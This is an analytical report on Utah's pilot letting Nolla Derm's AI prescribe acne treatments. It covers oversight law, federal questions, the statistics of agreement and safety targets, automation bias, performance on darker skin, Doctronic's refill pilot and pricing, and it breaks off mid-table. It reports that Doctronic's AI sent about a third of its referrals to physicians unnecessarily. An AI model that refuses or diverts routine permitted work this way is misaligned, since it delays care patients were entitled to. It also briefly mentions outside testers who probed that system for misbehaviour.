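Under the draft, a review is meaningful only if a licensed provider evaluates the specific output for the specific patient before it reaches that patient, and has the authority to change or reject it. The draft excludes checking only a sample, checking after the patient has the output, and confirming only that the system ran or a form is complete. It also excludes arrangements in which the output goes ahead unless a clinician stops it, and review by clinicians whose caseload, schedule or lack of information keeps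 them from judging each case properly.

Stage one would make Nolla Derm an assistive system, because two physicians review each prescription before it is issued and can refuse it. The volume is small, at 100 patients over four weeks, or about 25 a week. The physicians have only photographs and a questionnaire to go on, but doctors already treat acne remotely with much the same information.

Stage two is harder to classify. It closely matches the directive class because the software acts first, follows preapproved pathways and gets a physician's review later. But a later review isn't meaningful under the draft's test, so the autonomous class also seems to fit. Directive is the more natural label while a physician still reviews every case. Stage three belongs in the autonomous class because most prescriptions would get no review.

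The company has emphasized that physicians take part in all three stages, but by the draft's standard, their role in the last two would not count as meaningful review. That weakens Nolla's assurances about oversight but supports Wenus's claim, because an AI that prescribes without meaningful review is much closer to "end-to-end" than one whose prescriptions need two signatures.

The draft would allow directive and autonomous systems only under regulatory mitigation agreements like Nolla's, and no such agreement could waive malpractice liability. Anyone who controls such a system would count as a health care provider and could be sued for malpractice. Control includes the "practical ability" to configure, constrain or disable the system, so Nolla would clearly qualify. A supervising physician who could switch the software off might also qualify. A patient could recover full damages from any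 one controller.

The law would presume that physicians who rely on an AI's incorrect output have met the standard of care, unless a reasonable provider would have caught the error. This presumption could help Nolla's reviewers in stage one, but it wouldn't protect the company.

A law from the 2027 session could easily take effect during the pilot. If one does, the agreement allows the office to require an amendment. The existing terms stay in force until the parties sign it, and the agreement ends if they can't settle on one. Nolla would probably have little to renegotiate, since it already operates under an agreement and can still be sued for malpractice.

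### Federal law

Utah can waive only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot leaves several federal questions open. One is whether Nolla's software is a medical device and, if so, whether it needs FDA review and whether it got permission before the pilot began. Another is whether an AI may prescribe at all or only a licensed human may.

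The physician of record is probably the answer to the last question. Federal law requires a licensed practitioner's prescription, and each of Nolla's will carry a licensed practitioner's name. This argument is hard to fault in stage one, because physicians approve each prescription. From stage two on, it depends on treating a physician's agreement to the protocol as a decision about each patient. A court might accept that, but the federal statute was written for human prescribers and doesn't clearly allow it.

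The device question looks harder for Nolla. Federal law generally treats software as a device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that supports clinicians' decisions, if it doesn't analyze medical images and the clinician can independently check the basis for its advice. Nolla Derm would have trouble meeting either condition, because it grades a disease from a face scan and, from stage two on, acts before any clinician decides. The FDA could still choose not to enforce its rules, as it does for many health apps it considers low-risk.

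Utah's contract makes Nolla responsible for obtaining any federal permission it needs and showing it to the office on request. The office says, correctly, that its pilots do not interfere with the FDA's authority over software and devices, but this doesn't establish that Nolla has satisfied the FDA.

Congress has not passed a comprehensive law on medical AI, so states are passing their own. Legislators introduced more than 280 bills on AI in health care in the first half of 2026, and 33 had become law across 22 states by the end of July, according to Tanner. The federal government is moving toward lighter rules in some areas. From December 28, 2026, a federal rule will stop requiring certified health record systems to disclose how their predictive tools work, as Nonalgorithmic reported. A draft bill from Senator Bill Cassidy would go further by having Medicare test payment for AI that performs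 a clinical function on its own.

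## How well the AI's prescribing has been tested

According to ASCO AI in Oncology, Nolla said when it announced the pilot that licensed clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its software's treatment recommendations in real-world cases. This figure is the main evidence that the software prescribes well. Nolla has not published the number of cases, who the clinicians were, whether they saw the software's choice before making their own, or what counted as agreement.

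The number of cases determines how precise the figure is. If clinicians agreed in 48 cases out of 50, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 87% to 99%. If they agreed in 960 out of 1,000, it would lie between about 95% and 97%. (These are 95% confidence intervals, ranges from a method that captures the true value about 95 times in 100.)

The clinicians probably saw the software's choice first. The cases most likely come from Nolla's earlier $59 service, since the company published the 96% figure as the pilot began. Athletech News described that service as including "clinician-reviewed treatment plans", which suggests that clinicians were given a plan and approved or changed it. If so, the figure is an approval rate, and nobody knows how often those clinicians would have reached the same plan unaided. Some of the plans may also have involved pharmacy-mixed products instead of the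 pilot's eight drugs.

The results also depend on how agreement is defined. If the software picks adapalene and the clinician would have picked tretinoin, a closely related drug, the clinician would still call the choice acceptable, but a strict comparison would count it as a disagreement. Acceptability is arguably the better measure for acne, where several treatments are often reasonable, but it produces higher numbers.

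It would also help to know which cases Nolla counted. If the software had already passed the difficult patients to a clinician, the 96% covers only the easier ones. That's a fair test of a product meant for easy cases, as long as the company also reports how many patients the software passed to a clinician.

Like Nolla, many health AI companies have little evidence that their tools work. Brian Anderson of the Coalition for Health AI considers this lack of proof the industry's biggest obstacle, ahead of policy, according to Hughes (2026) in *CHAI’s CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap*.

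### When most patients get the same plan

High agreement is easy to reach if nearly everyone gets the same treatment. Suppose the software and a physician separately chose between only two plans, a standard one and an alternative for sensitive skin, for the same 100 patients. The numbers below are invented.

| | Physician chose standard | Physician chose alternative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chose standard | 86 | 3 | 89 |
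| AI chose alternative | 2 | 9 | 11 |
| Total | 88 | 12 | 100 |

The AI and the physician agree in 95 cases, which would meet the pilot's 95% target. But the physician thinks 12 patients need the alternative to the default, and the AI misses three of them, or a quarter.

Statisticians often correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

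Chance agreement is how often the two would match if each assigned plans at random in its usual proportions. Both would pick the standard plan for 0.89 × 0.88, or about 78%, of patients and the alternative for 0.11 × 0.12, or about 1%, for a total of roughly 80%. Kappa is therefore (0.95 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80), or 0.75. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, so 0.75 is good, though less impressive than the 95% raw agreement might sound.

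A program that gave everyone the standard plan without using the photographs would agree with this physician 88% of the time and have a kappa of zero. If 95 patients in 100 needed the standard plan, the same program would reach the state's target. But if physicians and the AI each used all eight of the pilot's drugs equally often, chance agreement would be 12.5%, and 95% agreement would give a kappa of 0.94. Nolla hasn't published how often the software chooses each plan, so nobody outside the company can tell which case is closer to the truth.

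In its basic form, kappa treats all disagreements as equally bad, so choosing a slightly stronger gel than the physician would have counts the same as giving a cream to someone with deep, scarring nodules. Suppose five of the first 100 patients had rosacea, and the software called it acne in all five but made no other mistakes. Even if the physicians caught every one, agreement would be 95% and the software would pass. A useful report would list each disagreement and how serious it was.

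### Physicians who see the AI's answer first

People tend to accept a computer's suggestion even when it contains a mistake they would have noticed on their own. Researchers call this automation bias, and it can raise the agreement rate without any improvement in the software.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had taken a course on using AI, and they worked through six written cases with advice from a language model. One group got sound advice throughout, while the other got advice with planted errors in three cases. The first group scored about 85% on diagnostic reasoning and the second about 73%. Because no group worked without AI, the trial can't separate the harm of bad advice from the loss of good advice. Still, it shows that trained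 physicians did not reliably catch the errors.

An older experiment is closer to Nolla's case because it used images. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists rated about 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced fell from about 80% to 20%.

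The effect may be much smaller for Nolla, because acne is a more familiar problem than an ambiguous mammogram and reviewers in the first stage have only about 25 cases a week. But the design makes the effect more likely, because both physicians review a prescription that the AI has already written, so it can influence both of them even if neither knows what the other thinks.

Fear of lawsuits could push reviewers the same way, because overruling an AI that turns out to be right looks worse than making the same mistake alone. In a Brown University study summarized by Nonalgorithmic, 652 adults judged a malpractice case against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. 56.3% sided with the patient when no AI was involved, compared with 72.9% when an AI had flagged the bleed. This pressure is probably weak here, since a poorly chosen acne cream is unlikely to lead to a trial.

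A simple remedy is to have physicians record their own choice before they see the software's. This might also protect the physicians. In a second study that Nonalgorithmic cited, about 75% of participants sided against a radiologist who read a scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it before the flag.

Nolla could also add a few deliberately wrong prescriptions to the review queue and count how many the physicians caught, much as airport security systems add fake images of weapons to bag scans to test screeners. If physicians caught nine out of ten planted errors, their approval of the real prescriptions would be much better evidence than it is now that those prescriptions were sound.

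### What the pilot's safety targets can detect

The pilot's targets of 95% agreement and no serious adverse events are sensible, but with this few patients, meeting them wouldn't rule out fairly large problems.

Agreement in 95 of 100 cases is compatible with a true rate of about 89% to 98%. Software with a true rate of 90% would disagree twice as often as the target allows but still have about a 6% chance of passing. Even if the company's 96% figure were exactly right, Nolla Derm would have about a one in five chance of missing the target in its first 100 cases. In a second stage with 500 patients, 475 agreements would narrow the range for the true rate to about 93% to 97%.

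The calculation assumes one verdict per patient, but stage one has two physicians. Suppose each physician agreed with the AI in 96 of 100 cases. Both would agree with it in 96 cases if they objected to the same four, but in 92 if they objected to different ones. In the second situation, the software would pass or fail depending on whether "agreement with physicians" means agreement with both or an average of the two. The company doesn't specify which in its published description of the target.

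If no serious event occurs among n patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, which is 3% for 100 patients. If the true risk were 3%, each patient would have a 97% chance of avoiding harm, and the chance that all 100 would avoid it is 0.97^100, or about 5%.

With 500 patients and no serious events, the upper limit falls to about 0.6%. At that rate, there would be 60 serious events if the app later treated 10,000 people. The real risk of topical acne drugs is almost certainly far lower. Doctors have prescribed them for decades, and the company relied on this record when it called acne treatment "well understood, low risk, and backed by decades of clinical evidence", according to ABC News. But because the record comes from doctors' prescribing, it doesn't show how often software gives the drugs to the wrong person. The pilot's own count is the only direct evidence of that.

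The count could also miss harms that are slow to appear, because stage one can end after four weeks, and a patient who joined in the last week might have used the cream for only a few days. That is usually long enough for an allergic reaction to show up, but not for scarring from undertreated acne or harm to a pregnancy that began after the questionnaire.

In stage three, a physician checks 10% of prescriptions each month. If the sample is random and five prescriptions in a month are faulty, the chance that it includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. The chance of detecting one is at most 41%, because the physician may not recognize a faulty prescription. If physicians recognized only half of the faulty prescriptions they checked, it would be about 23%.

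Sampling is better at catching errors that recur, as those from a flaw in one of the preapproved plans would. If the same fault produced five bad prescriptions every month, the chance of sampling at least one would rise to 79% after three months.

Physicians must also review every case with an escalation or a side effect, which is much better than sampling alone. The sample therefore matters mainly for catching errors that patients don't report.

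Software updates could also make the results out of date. If Nolla retrained its model after the first 100 patients, their agreement rate would describe a version no longer in use. The cybersecurity measures in the Utah Department of Commerce's contract include software integrity checks and a separate testing environment, but those protect against tampering and accidents. Nolla has not published whether a new model's agreement rate would have to be measured again. The state's draft law of November 2026 addresses the general problem by requiring hospitals to record which version of each AI tool they are running, according to Nonalgorithmic.

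### AI and photographs of acne

No one has published a study of Nolla's own models. Researchers have tested other systems on grading acne from photographs, which is a large part of what Nolla Derm has to do, and the results are encouraging.

*Evaluation of an acne lesion detection and severity grading model for Chinese population in online and offline healthcare scenarios* (Gao et al., 2025) describes a system that finds individual spots and then grades the whole face. It uses a Vision Transformer, the type of model Nolla uses, according to a job-site profile. Gao and colleagues tested the system on pictures from online consultations and hospital visits, and its grades were right about 90% of the time in both settings. It did better than junior dermatologists and about as well as senior ones.

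Earlier systems that worked from smartphone pictures did somewhat worse. In *Automatic Acne Object Detection and Acne Severity Grading Using Smartphone Images and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Huynh and colleagues trained a system on 1,572 images labeled by dermatologists, and it assigned the right grade about 85% of the time. In *Development and accuracy of an artificial intelligence algorithm for acne grading from smartphone photographs* (2019), Seité and colleagues reached 68% with nearly 6,000 pictures of about 1,000 patients. The three systems used different grading scales and different patients, so the rise from 68% to 90% doesn't reliably measure progress. But image models have improved a lot since 2019, and a company starting in 2024 should be able to match the best of these results.

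In such studies, a grade counts as "right" if it matches the dermatologists' grade. If two dermatologists gave the same grade to 80 faces out of 100, software that graded as well as they did would look only about 80% accurate when compared with either one. Researchers can reduce this problem by having several experts grade each picture and using their consensus, or by having them count spots instead of giving an overall impression.

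Overall accuracy also doesn't show which mistakes the software makes. Confusing mild with moderate acne may hardly matter, since the treatments overlap, but a patient whose severe acne is graded as moderate stays in the automated process and doesn't reach a clinician. If four people in a group of 100 had severe acne, a system could miss all four and still grade 96% of the faces correctly.

Grading also assumes that the patient has acne. *A Novel Convolutional Neural Network for the Diagnosis and Classification of Rosacea* (Zhao and colleagues, 2021) describes a system trained on more than 24,000 photographs from Chinese patients. It distinguished rosacea from acne with about 93% accuracy, but was only about 76% accurate when separating rosacea from eczema and seborrheic dermatitis, a scaly rash that also affects the face. Software can therefore learn to tell rosacea from acne, the distinction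 that matters most for Nolla, if its developers train it on both. The 1,600 conditions in Nolla's reported training data probably included rosacea, but that doesn't show how accurately the app identifies it.

The closest published match for Nolla's combination of pictures and questions is a Google system described in *A deep learning system for differential diagnosis of skin diseases* (Liu et al., 2020). The system used photographs and a patient's medical history to choose among 26 common conditions, including acne. On 963 cases, its first choice matched the answer of a panel of three dermatologists 66% of the time. Other dermatologists matched the panel 63% of the time, and primary care physicians 44%. Acne is easier to diagnose than most of the conditions in the study, so these percentages would not apply directly to Nolla.

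The gap between dermatologists and primary care physicians matters, though, because the pilot's agreement rate depends on who reviews the prescriptions. The company describes the reviewers as "licensed physicians" and doesn't mention dermatologists. Zaid Fadul, who is on the team overseeing the pilot, is a fellow of the American Academy of Family Physicians, judging by the credentials listed in ASCO AI in Oncology. Family doctors routinely treat acne and are qualified to review these prescriptions. But they may miss some of the lookalike conditions the software misses, and the pilot would record those cases as agreement. They might also overrule the software when it was right.

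### Darker skin

Inflamed acne often looks brown or purple on dark skin. The two Asian studies of acne grading don't show how well software grades such acne, because probably few of their patients had very dark skin.

Research on other skin diseases gives reason for concern. *Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set* (Daneshjou et al., 2022) tested three well-known systems on 656 photographs with confirmed diagnoses. All three were worse at telling malignant from benign growths on dark skin than on light skin. Training one system further on the diverse images closed the gap, so the problem lay largely in the training data and developers can fix it.

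Human reviewers are not a complete safeguard. *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (Groh et al., 2024) tested 389 dermatologists and 459 primary care physicians on 364 images of 46 diseases. Both groups were about four percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin. AI suggestions made both groups more accurate overall, but they widened the gap among primary care physicians by helping them more on light skin. The AI itself was about equally accurate on both skin tones. The wider gap would matter if Nolla's reviewers are mostly generalists.

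Utah is a poor place to test how well the software works on dark skin. Fewer than 2% of its residents are Black, so if Nolla's patients resembled the state's population, the first 100 would include one or two Black patients, and 500 would include fewer than ten. Dark skin isn't limited to Black patients, but the numbers would still be small. Even if the software made no mistakes with ten dark-skinned patients, its true error rate for such patients could be as high as about 26%. To get a useful answer, Nolla would have to recruit darker-skinned patients deliberately or test the software on photographs from other states. It could start testing on photographs immediately, without prescribing anything.

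### Whether patients' skin clears

A physician and an AI can agree on a treatment that doesn't work. Nobody appears to have published a controlled trial in which an AI chose the treatment for acne and researchers measured whether patients' skin improved.

Without a comparison group, before-and-after pictures of Nolla's patients couldn't show how much of any improvement was due to the treatment. People tend to seek help when their acne is at its worst, so many would improve somewhat anyway. In trials of acne drugs, patients who use the cream without the active ingredient also improve, often losing a quarter or more of their spots.

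Older research on remote care offers a good model for such a trial. *A randomized trial to evaluate the efficacy of online follow-up visits in the management of acne* (Watson and colleagues, 2010) assigned 151 patients with mild to moderate acne to follow-up visits either in the office or online. The online patients sent in photographs and answered questions, much as Nolla's do. The number of inflamed spots fell by an average of about seven in the online group and about nine in the office group, a difference small enough to be due to chance. This supports the idea that photographs and a questionnaire can be enough to manage acne. But dermatologists made all the decisions, and the online visits came after treatment had begun, whereas Utah's pilot concerns the first prescription.

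A trial of Nolla could randomly assign new patients to a plan from its software or one from a dermatologist who had the same photographs and answers. After 12 weeks, assessors who didn't know which kind of plan each patient had received would grade the patients' skin. If about 40% of patients in both groups ended up clear or almost clear, the trial would need roughly 375 people in each group to show with reasonable confidence that the AI was no more than ten percentage points worse. That is more than the first two stages of the pilot will include, but a company that has sold its app in more than 40 states could plausibly recruit that many. Physicians could approve the AI's plans where the law requires it, as long as the researchers recorded every change the physicians made.

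In a cheaper first test, dermatologists with no ties to Nolla could choose a treatment for each of the pilot's first 100 patients from the same scans and answers, without seeing the software's choices. University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health, two of the state's outside evaluators, would be natural places to do it. The dermatologists would need to see the patients' faces, which may require consent under the contract's rule on identifying details. The test would produce a kappa, an agreement rate free of automation bias, and a list of the patients a specialist would have kept out of the automated process.

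## Earlier AI prescribing systems and the claim to be first

Doctronic got Utah's permission for an AI to prescribe before Nolla did. It signed its agreement in October 2025, almost a year before Nolla, and announced it with the state on January 6, 2026. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes the program as the first state-approved one in the country to let an AI legally take part in decisions about prescription renewals. Nolla's claim to be first therefore depends on how much its permission differs from Doctronic's, and on whether anyone abroad had already gone further.

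### What Doctronic's AI may decide

Doctronic runs a free chatbot that answers health questions and sells video visits with human doctors for $39. In the Utah pilot, its AI may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed the drug. It can't prescribe a new drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances such as opioids.

The signed contract, still titled *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, sets out the steps for renewing a prescription. The patient opens an account, proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. Doctronic then looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, a national network that carries prescription records. If the dose has changed, a physician takes the case. Otherwise the chatbot asks what the drug is for and whether it is working. It also asks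 about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent lab tests, then either renews the prescription or passes the case to a physician.

Nolla's AI has the harder decision to make, but a mistake by Doctronic's AI could do much more harm than a poorly chosen acne cream. Doctronic's list of about 190 drugs includes apixaban, a blood thinner. It originally also included flecainide, a heart rhythm drug that can itself cause dangerous rhythms, and butalbital, a habit-forming sedative found in some headache pills, but the state has since removed both.

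The contract has three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician checks renewals before they go to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a physician checks every decision afterward. After that, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month.

The state later made the first phase harder to complete. Each group of medications must now reach 250 filled prescriptions of its own before it can advance, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. If those groups match the nine drug classes in the contract, the whole list would need 2,250 reviewed prescriptions. The change is sensible because a good record with blood pressure pills is weak evidence of how the system would handle antidepressants. But the new requirement takes longer to meet, and the agreement ran only until October 2026 unless the office extended it.

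### What the first five months showed

In May 2026, the state published results for the pilot's first five months. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The AI passed the other 28% of cases to a physician, who considered 69% of those referrals appropriate and the rest overly cautious.

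Out of 100 requests, the AI would recommend about 72 renewals. The physician would accept 65 or 66 of these (91%) and ask for more information, such as a lab result, in the other six or seven. The physician would consider about 19 of the 28 referrals right and about nine unnecessary. The two would therefore agree in roughly 85 cases. Cohen's kappa would be about 0.6, assuming the physician would have renewed the prescription in all the unnecessary referrals. That is reasonable agreement for a new system, but even the 91% agreement on renewals would miss the 95% target that Nolla has to meet. Doctronic's contract lists physician agreement as something to measure but sets no minimum.

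The results also include a higher figure of 97%, which counts every renewal that either the first or a second physician accepted. The second physician reviewed a case only when the first wanted more information, so the AI's decision had two chances to be approved. If a second physician had also reviewed the renewals that the first accepted, some of those would probably have drawn objections too.

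The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the Medical Licensing Board, has a better comparison. It reports that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other, but doesn't give the numbers. The sample was small and Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing, so the state has started an independent review.

Most of the AI's known errors were overly cautious. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quoted the policy office's comment in the data sheet that "overcaution is appropriate and welcome" in a new system. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That would spare some patients an unnecessary wait, but the system would probably also approve more renewals that a physician would have questioned.

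About three months into the pilot, the Utah Department of Commerce reported that neither Doctronic nor the public had told it of any serious safety incident. It also published risk ratings, from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk", for cases in which the AI and a physician disagreed. These ratings come from Doctronic's own analyses. Physicians were checking every request, so the ratings estimate what could have gone wrong without that check. The law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman, in *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026), mistakenly described the ratings as applying to "reported incidents".

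The state also received a report from outside testers who had tried to make the system misbehave and found possible weaknesses. The state thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. It had no strong evidence of benefits yet, only anecdotes about benefits such as round-the-clock service and help in several languages.

### The licensing board asks for a halt

Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, published an early critique of Utah's prescription renewal pilot in JAMA Health Forum in March 2026. According to Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the critique credited the pilot with meaningful safeguards but found little pre-launch evidence of how well the system performed. There were no plans for an independent evaluation or for publishing results, and Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability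 for errors.

The state has since acted on the last three points. It started the outside review, published data and had the terms clarified. Nolla's contract bars the company from disclaiming liability for harm caused by the AI's outputs, so criticism of the earlier pilot seems to have improved the later one.

Doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in, and may then find something else wrong. Mello is also concerned about losing these visits, a problem that is harder to fix. The loss matters less for a young adult with acne than for someone with diabetes, but a dermatologist who sees an acne patient in person might notice a suspicious mole.

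On April 20, 2026, 11 of the licensing board's 14 members went further and signed a letter urging the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of the agreement only after the launch. They argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, not paperwork, because someone has to reassess the patient, check for side effects and new drug interactions, and make sure the drug still works. They also warned against letting "AI or other financial motivations" override patient safety.

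The state refused the next day. The directors of the licensing division and the AI office argued in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician was reviewing every renewal, so the program was "already operating safely at the standard of care". They denied any interest in a company's profits and invited the board to review the data with them. In a footnote, they criticized the members for acting outside a public meeting. The board only advises the division, so it could not stop the pilot itself.

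The directors' reply is convincing about April, when the AI could not renew any prescription on its own. It is weaker on the later phases, which worried the board most, where the directors promised only that each phase would have to prove safe before the next began. The board's argument also applies more strongly to Nolla's first prescriptions.

The dispute changed how Utah runs these pilots. In its *Policy Memorandum* of May 6, 2026, the AI office considered whether Doctronic should need access to patients' existing health records, and the slides for the board list better record requirements among the improvements. The office and the board also set up the working group that now comments on new proposals. Nolla worked with the board before launching, according to ASCO AI in Oncology.

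*Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the board wanted Doctronic's pilot stopped. KUER's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the FDA had signaled it didn't plan to intervene.

### Utah's other pilots

Legion Health is a psychiatry clinic that signed its agreement in mid-March 2026, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*. Its AI may renew non-controlled drugs, such as common treatments for anxiety and depression, for stable patients, but it may not diagnose, start a drug or adjust a dose. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Smarter Psychiatry. Faster Refills. Safer Care* lists suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects and pregnancy as reasons to bring in a clinician at once. A clinician reviews the first 250 requests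 before renewal and the next 1,000 afterward.

August AI, a health companion app, got permission for routine refills at about the same time as Nolla got its permission. August's pilot had not begun by October 8.

The policy office groups Doctronic, Legion and August as refill pilots. It puts Nolla in a separate category, "care pathway pilots", in which an AI evaluates a patient's condition for the first time and recommends treatment. The only other company in that category is Expect Fitness, whose software will design pelvic floor exercises for women and won't prescribe drugs. This classification is good evidence for Nolla's claim to be first in the United States, because the office negotiated all five agreements and considers starting treatment different from renewing it, and riskier.

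Nolla isn't the first company with a Utah agreement that involves diagnosis. Dentacor got one in 2024 or 2025 for AI that helps diagnose certain dental conditions, according to JD Supra.

An earlier American rival would most likely have come from a state with a similar program, such as Arizona, Delaware, Texas or Wyoming, but none of these states is known to have let an AI issue initial prescriptions before October 2026. Doctronic might also have issued them first, since its founders told Fortune (2026) in January that they hoped to move on to new prescriptions, such as antibiotics, in low-risk cases.

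### "Possibly the world"

The strongest foreign rival for the claim to be first is a clinic that the Shanghai company Synyi AI opened with the Almoosa Health Group in Al-Ahsa, Saudi Arabia, in April 2025. Patients described their symptoms on a tablet to an "AI doctor" named Dr. Hua, and human assistants helped collect images and measurements. The software then proposed a diagnosis and a treatment plan, which a human doctor reviewed and signed. At launch the service covered about 30 respiratory illnesses, including asthma.

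Synyi's clinic was very close to the first stage of Nolla's pilot, but it came 18 months earlier and covered many more diseases. If a system can count as an end-to-end AI doctor when a doctor approves each prescription, Synyi was ahead of Nolla. Otherwise, Nolla most likely doesn't qualify yet either. Nolla can still claim to have official permission for a later stage in which the AI prescribes before any doctor looks at the case, whereas Synyi's clinic opened as a trial that required a doctor's signature.

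China is unlikely to have an earlier example, despite its many medical AI systems, because its 2022 rules for online health care forbid providers to use AI to generate prescriptions automatically.

AI systems were diagnosing without a clinician before Nolla Derm. In 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, which detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina without a specialist reading them. ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European certification in 2022 to report on healthy chest X-rays by itself. In Britain, Skin Analytics' DERM can clear harmless skin lesions without a dermatologist's review and sends suspicious ones to a specialist. These systems make diagnostic decisions, in DERM's case about a disease that can kill, but none of them prescribes.

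Wenus was right to include "possibly", because no worldwide register of prescribing software exists and a small program in a country with looser rules could easily have gone unnoticed.

### What companies mean by "AI doctor"

Nolla was not the first to use the label "AI doctor" either. Doctronic also uses it, though it states in a disclaimer that it does not practice medicine. On its dermatology page, the chatbot introduces itself as a "private and personal AI doctor specializing in dermatology", and a box invites users to "Get a diagnosis". Anyone who needs a new prescription has to see one of the company's human doctors.

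In the industry, an "AI doctor" is software that does some of the things people go to a doctor for. The label doesn't mean that the software has a license or may prescribe, or that no human doctor is involved. Investors used it for Nolla while clinicians still wrote all of its prescriptions, and Synyi used it for a system that needed a doctor's signature. *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor*, co-written by Doctronic's founders, compared their system with clinicians in 500 urgent-care telehealth cases. The leading diagnosis matched in 81% of cases and the treatment plan in 99.2%. Different diagnoses often lead to the same treatment, so treatment plans can match even when the diagnoses don't.

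Doctronic's disclaimer is hard to reconcile with its Utah contract, in which the state's licensing division agreed not to enforce its rules on unlicensed conduct against the company for using AI to renew prescriptions. Doctronic would probably not need that promise unless renewing a prescription were part of practicing medicine.

A licensed AI doctor may exist one day. Bressman criticized Utah's approach in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026) and has argued for a framework for licensing AI that works like a clinician. Utah's slides for the board include a similar long-term idea, which the state only wants to study for now. An AI would go through training evaluated by the FDA and a "digital residency" monitored by the state, and the licensing division would then supervise it.

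### The systems compared

The table covers routine cases. "Before" means a clinician must approve the AI's work before it affects the patient, and "after" means a clinician reviews some or all of it later. "None" means no clinician normally takes part. For the refill pilots, follow-up means the questions the AI asks at the next renewal.

| System | Intake | Diagnosis | Initial prescription | Renewal | Follow-up |
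|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nolla Derm, stage one | None | Before | Before | Before | None, unless problems arise |
| Nolla Derm, stages two and three (planned) | None | After | After | After | None, unless problems arise |
| Doctronic, Legion and August, first phase | None | Clinician only | Clinician only | Before | Before |
| Doctronic, Legion and August, later phases (planned) | None | Clinician only | Clinician only | After | After |
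| Synyi's Saudi clinic, at launch | Assistants help | Before | Before | Unknown | Unknown |
| DERM, for harmless lesions | Staff take photographs | None | Not offered | Not offered | Not offered |

Nolla's second row is the only one in which an AI diagnoses the patient and issues a first prescription before a clinician has looked at the case. That combination would be new, but the row is marked "planned".

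### Which "first" holds up

As far as anyone has shown, Nolla is the first company in the United States with a state's permission for an AI to issue initial prescriptions, which is what its own blog post claims. If renewals count as prescribing, it was not the first with permission for an AI to prescribe, because another company already had permission for an AI to renew prescriptions.

The claim to be first in the world remains unproven, and it could only apply to the permission Nolla has received. Nolla will have a stronger claim if its AI sends a prescription to a pharmacy without a doctor's prior approval before Doctronic or anyone abroad does.

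## Price, access and doctors' objections

Nolla charges $4.99 a month for Nolla Derm. ABC News reported that the company promised in a blog post to close "the access gap" in health care by sparing people the wait and expense of seeing a dermatologist.

The subscription covers the face scan, the treatment plan, any prescription, weekly check-ins and messages to a physician. Patients pay for the drugs separately, and would presumably also pay for any in-person care the app refers them to.

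The price may well rise. The post described $4.99 a month as a discounted rate, but Nolla has apparently not announced the full price. The current rate is unlikely to cover the cost of even the pilot's first stage. One hundred subscribers pay a total of $499 a month, which would buy roughly half a day of a physician's time, and two physicians have to review every prescription. Nolla's investors are probably paying for most of this stage.

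The only other price on record is $59 a month, which Nolla charged in 2025. A year of Nolla Derm now costs $59.88, about as much as one month of the old service. The prices aren't directly comparable, because the old service shipped medication to customers and seems to have included it in the price.

### What a year of treatment costs

A dermatologist visit typically costs $150 to $300, according to the Ground News summary that Responsibility2nd copied. That is plausible for uninsured patients, but insured patients often pay much less.

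Online services in which a human prescribes are closer competitors. Intermountain Health's *Better access to treatment for acne* describes one available in Utah for $39 plus the cost of medication. The patient fills in a questionnaire, and within 24 to 48 hours a pharmacist calls, who can prescribe an oral or topical drug or recommend an over-the-counter product. The service accepts patients from age 12, so it can treat the teenagers whom Nolla has to turn away.

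On the app Miiskin, patients choose a dermatologist licensed in their state and get an answer in one or two business days. A first consultation starts at $59 and a renewal costs $39. Curology's *Pricing and products* lists a custom acne formula at $29.95 a month. That price includes the drug, which a human provider prescribes.

Amazon's *Anti-aging skin care* advertises a 240-day supply of tretinoin to Prime members for $44.30, or about $67 a year for the drug itself. Doctors prescribe tretinoin for wrinkles as well as acne.

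The table assumes that the patient has no insurance, uses tretinoin all year and needs one or two consultations.

| Service | Who prescribes | Fees for one year | Fees plus $67 for tretinoin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nolla Derm | Software, with physician review | 12 × $4.99 = $60 | $127 |
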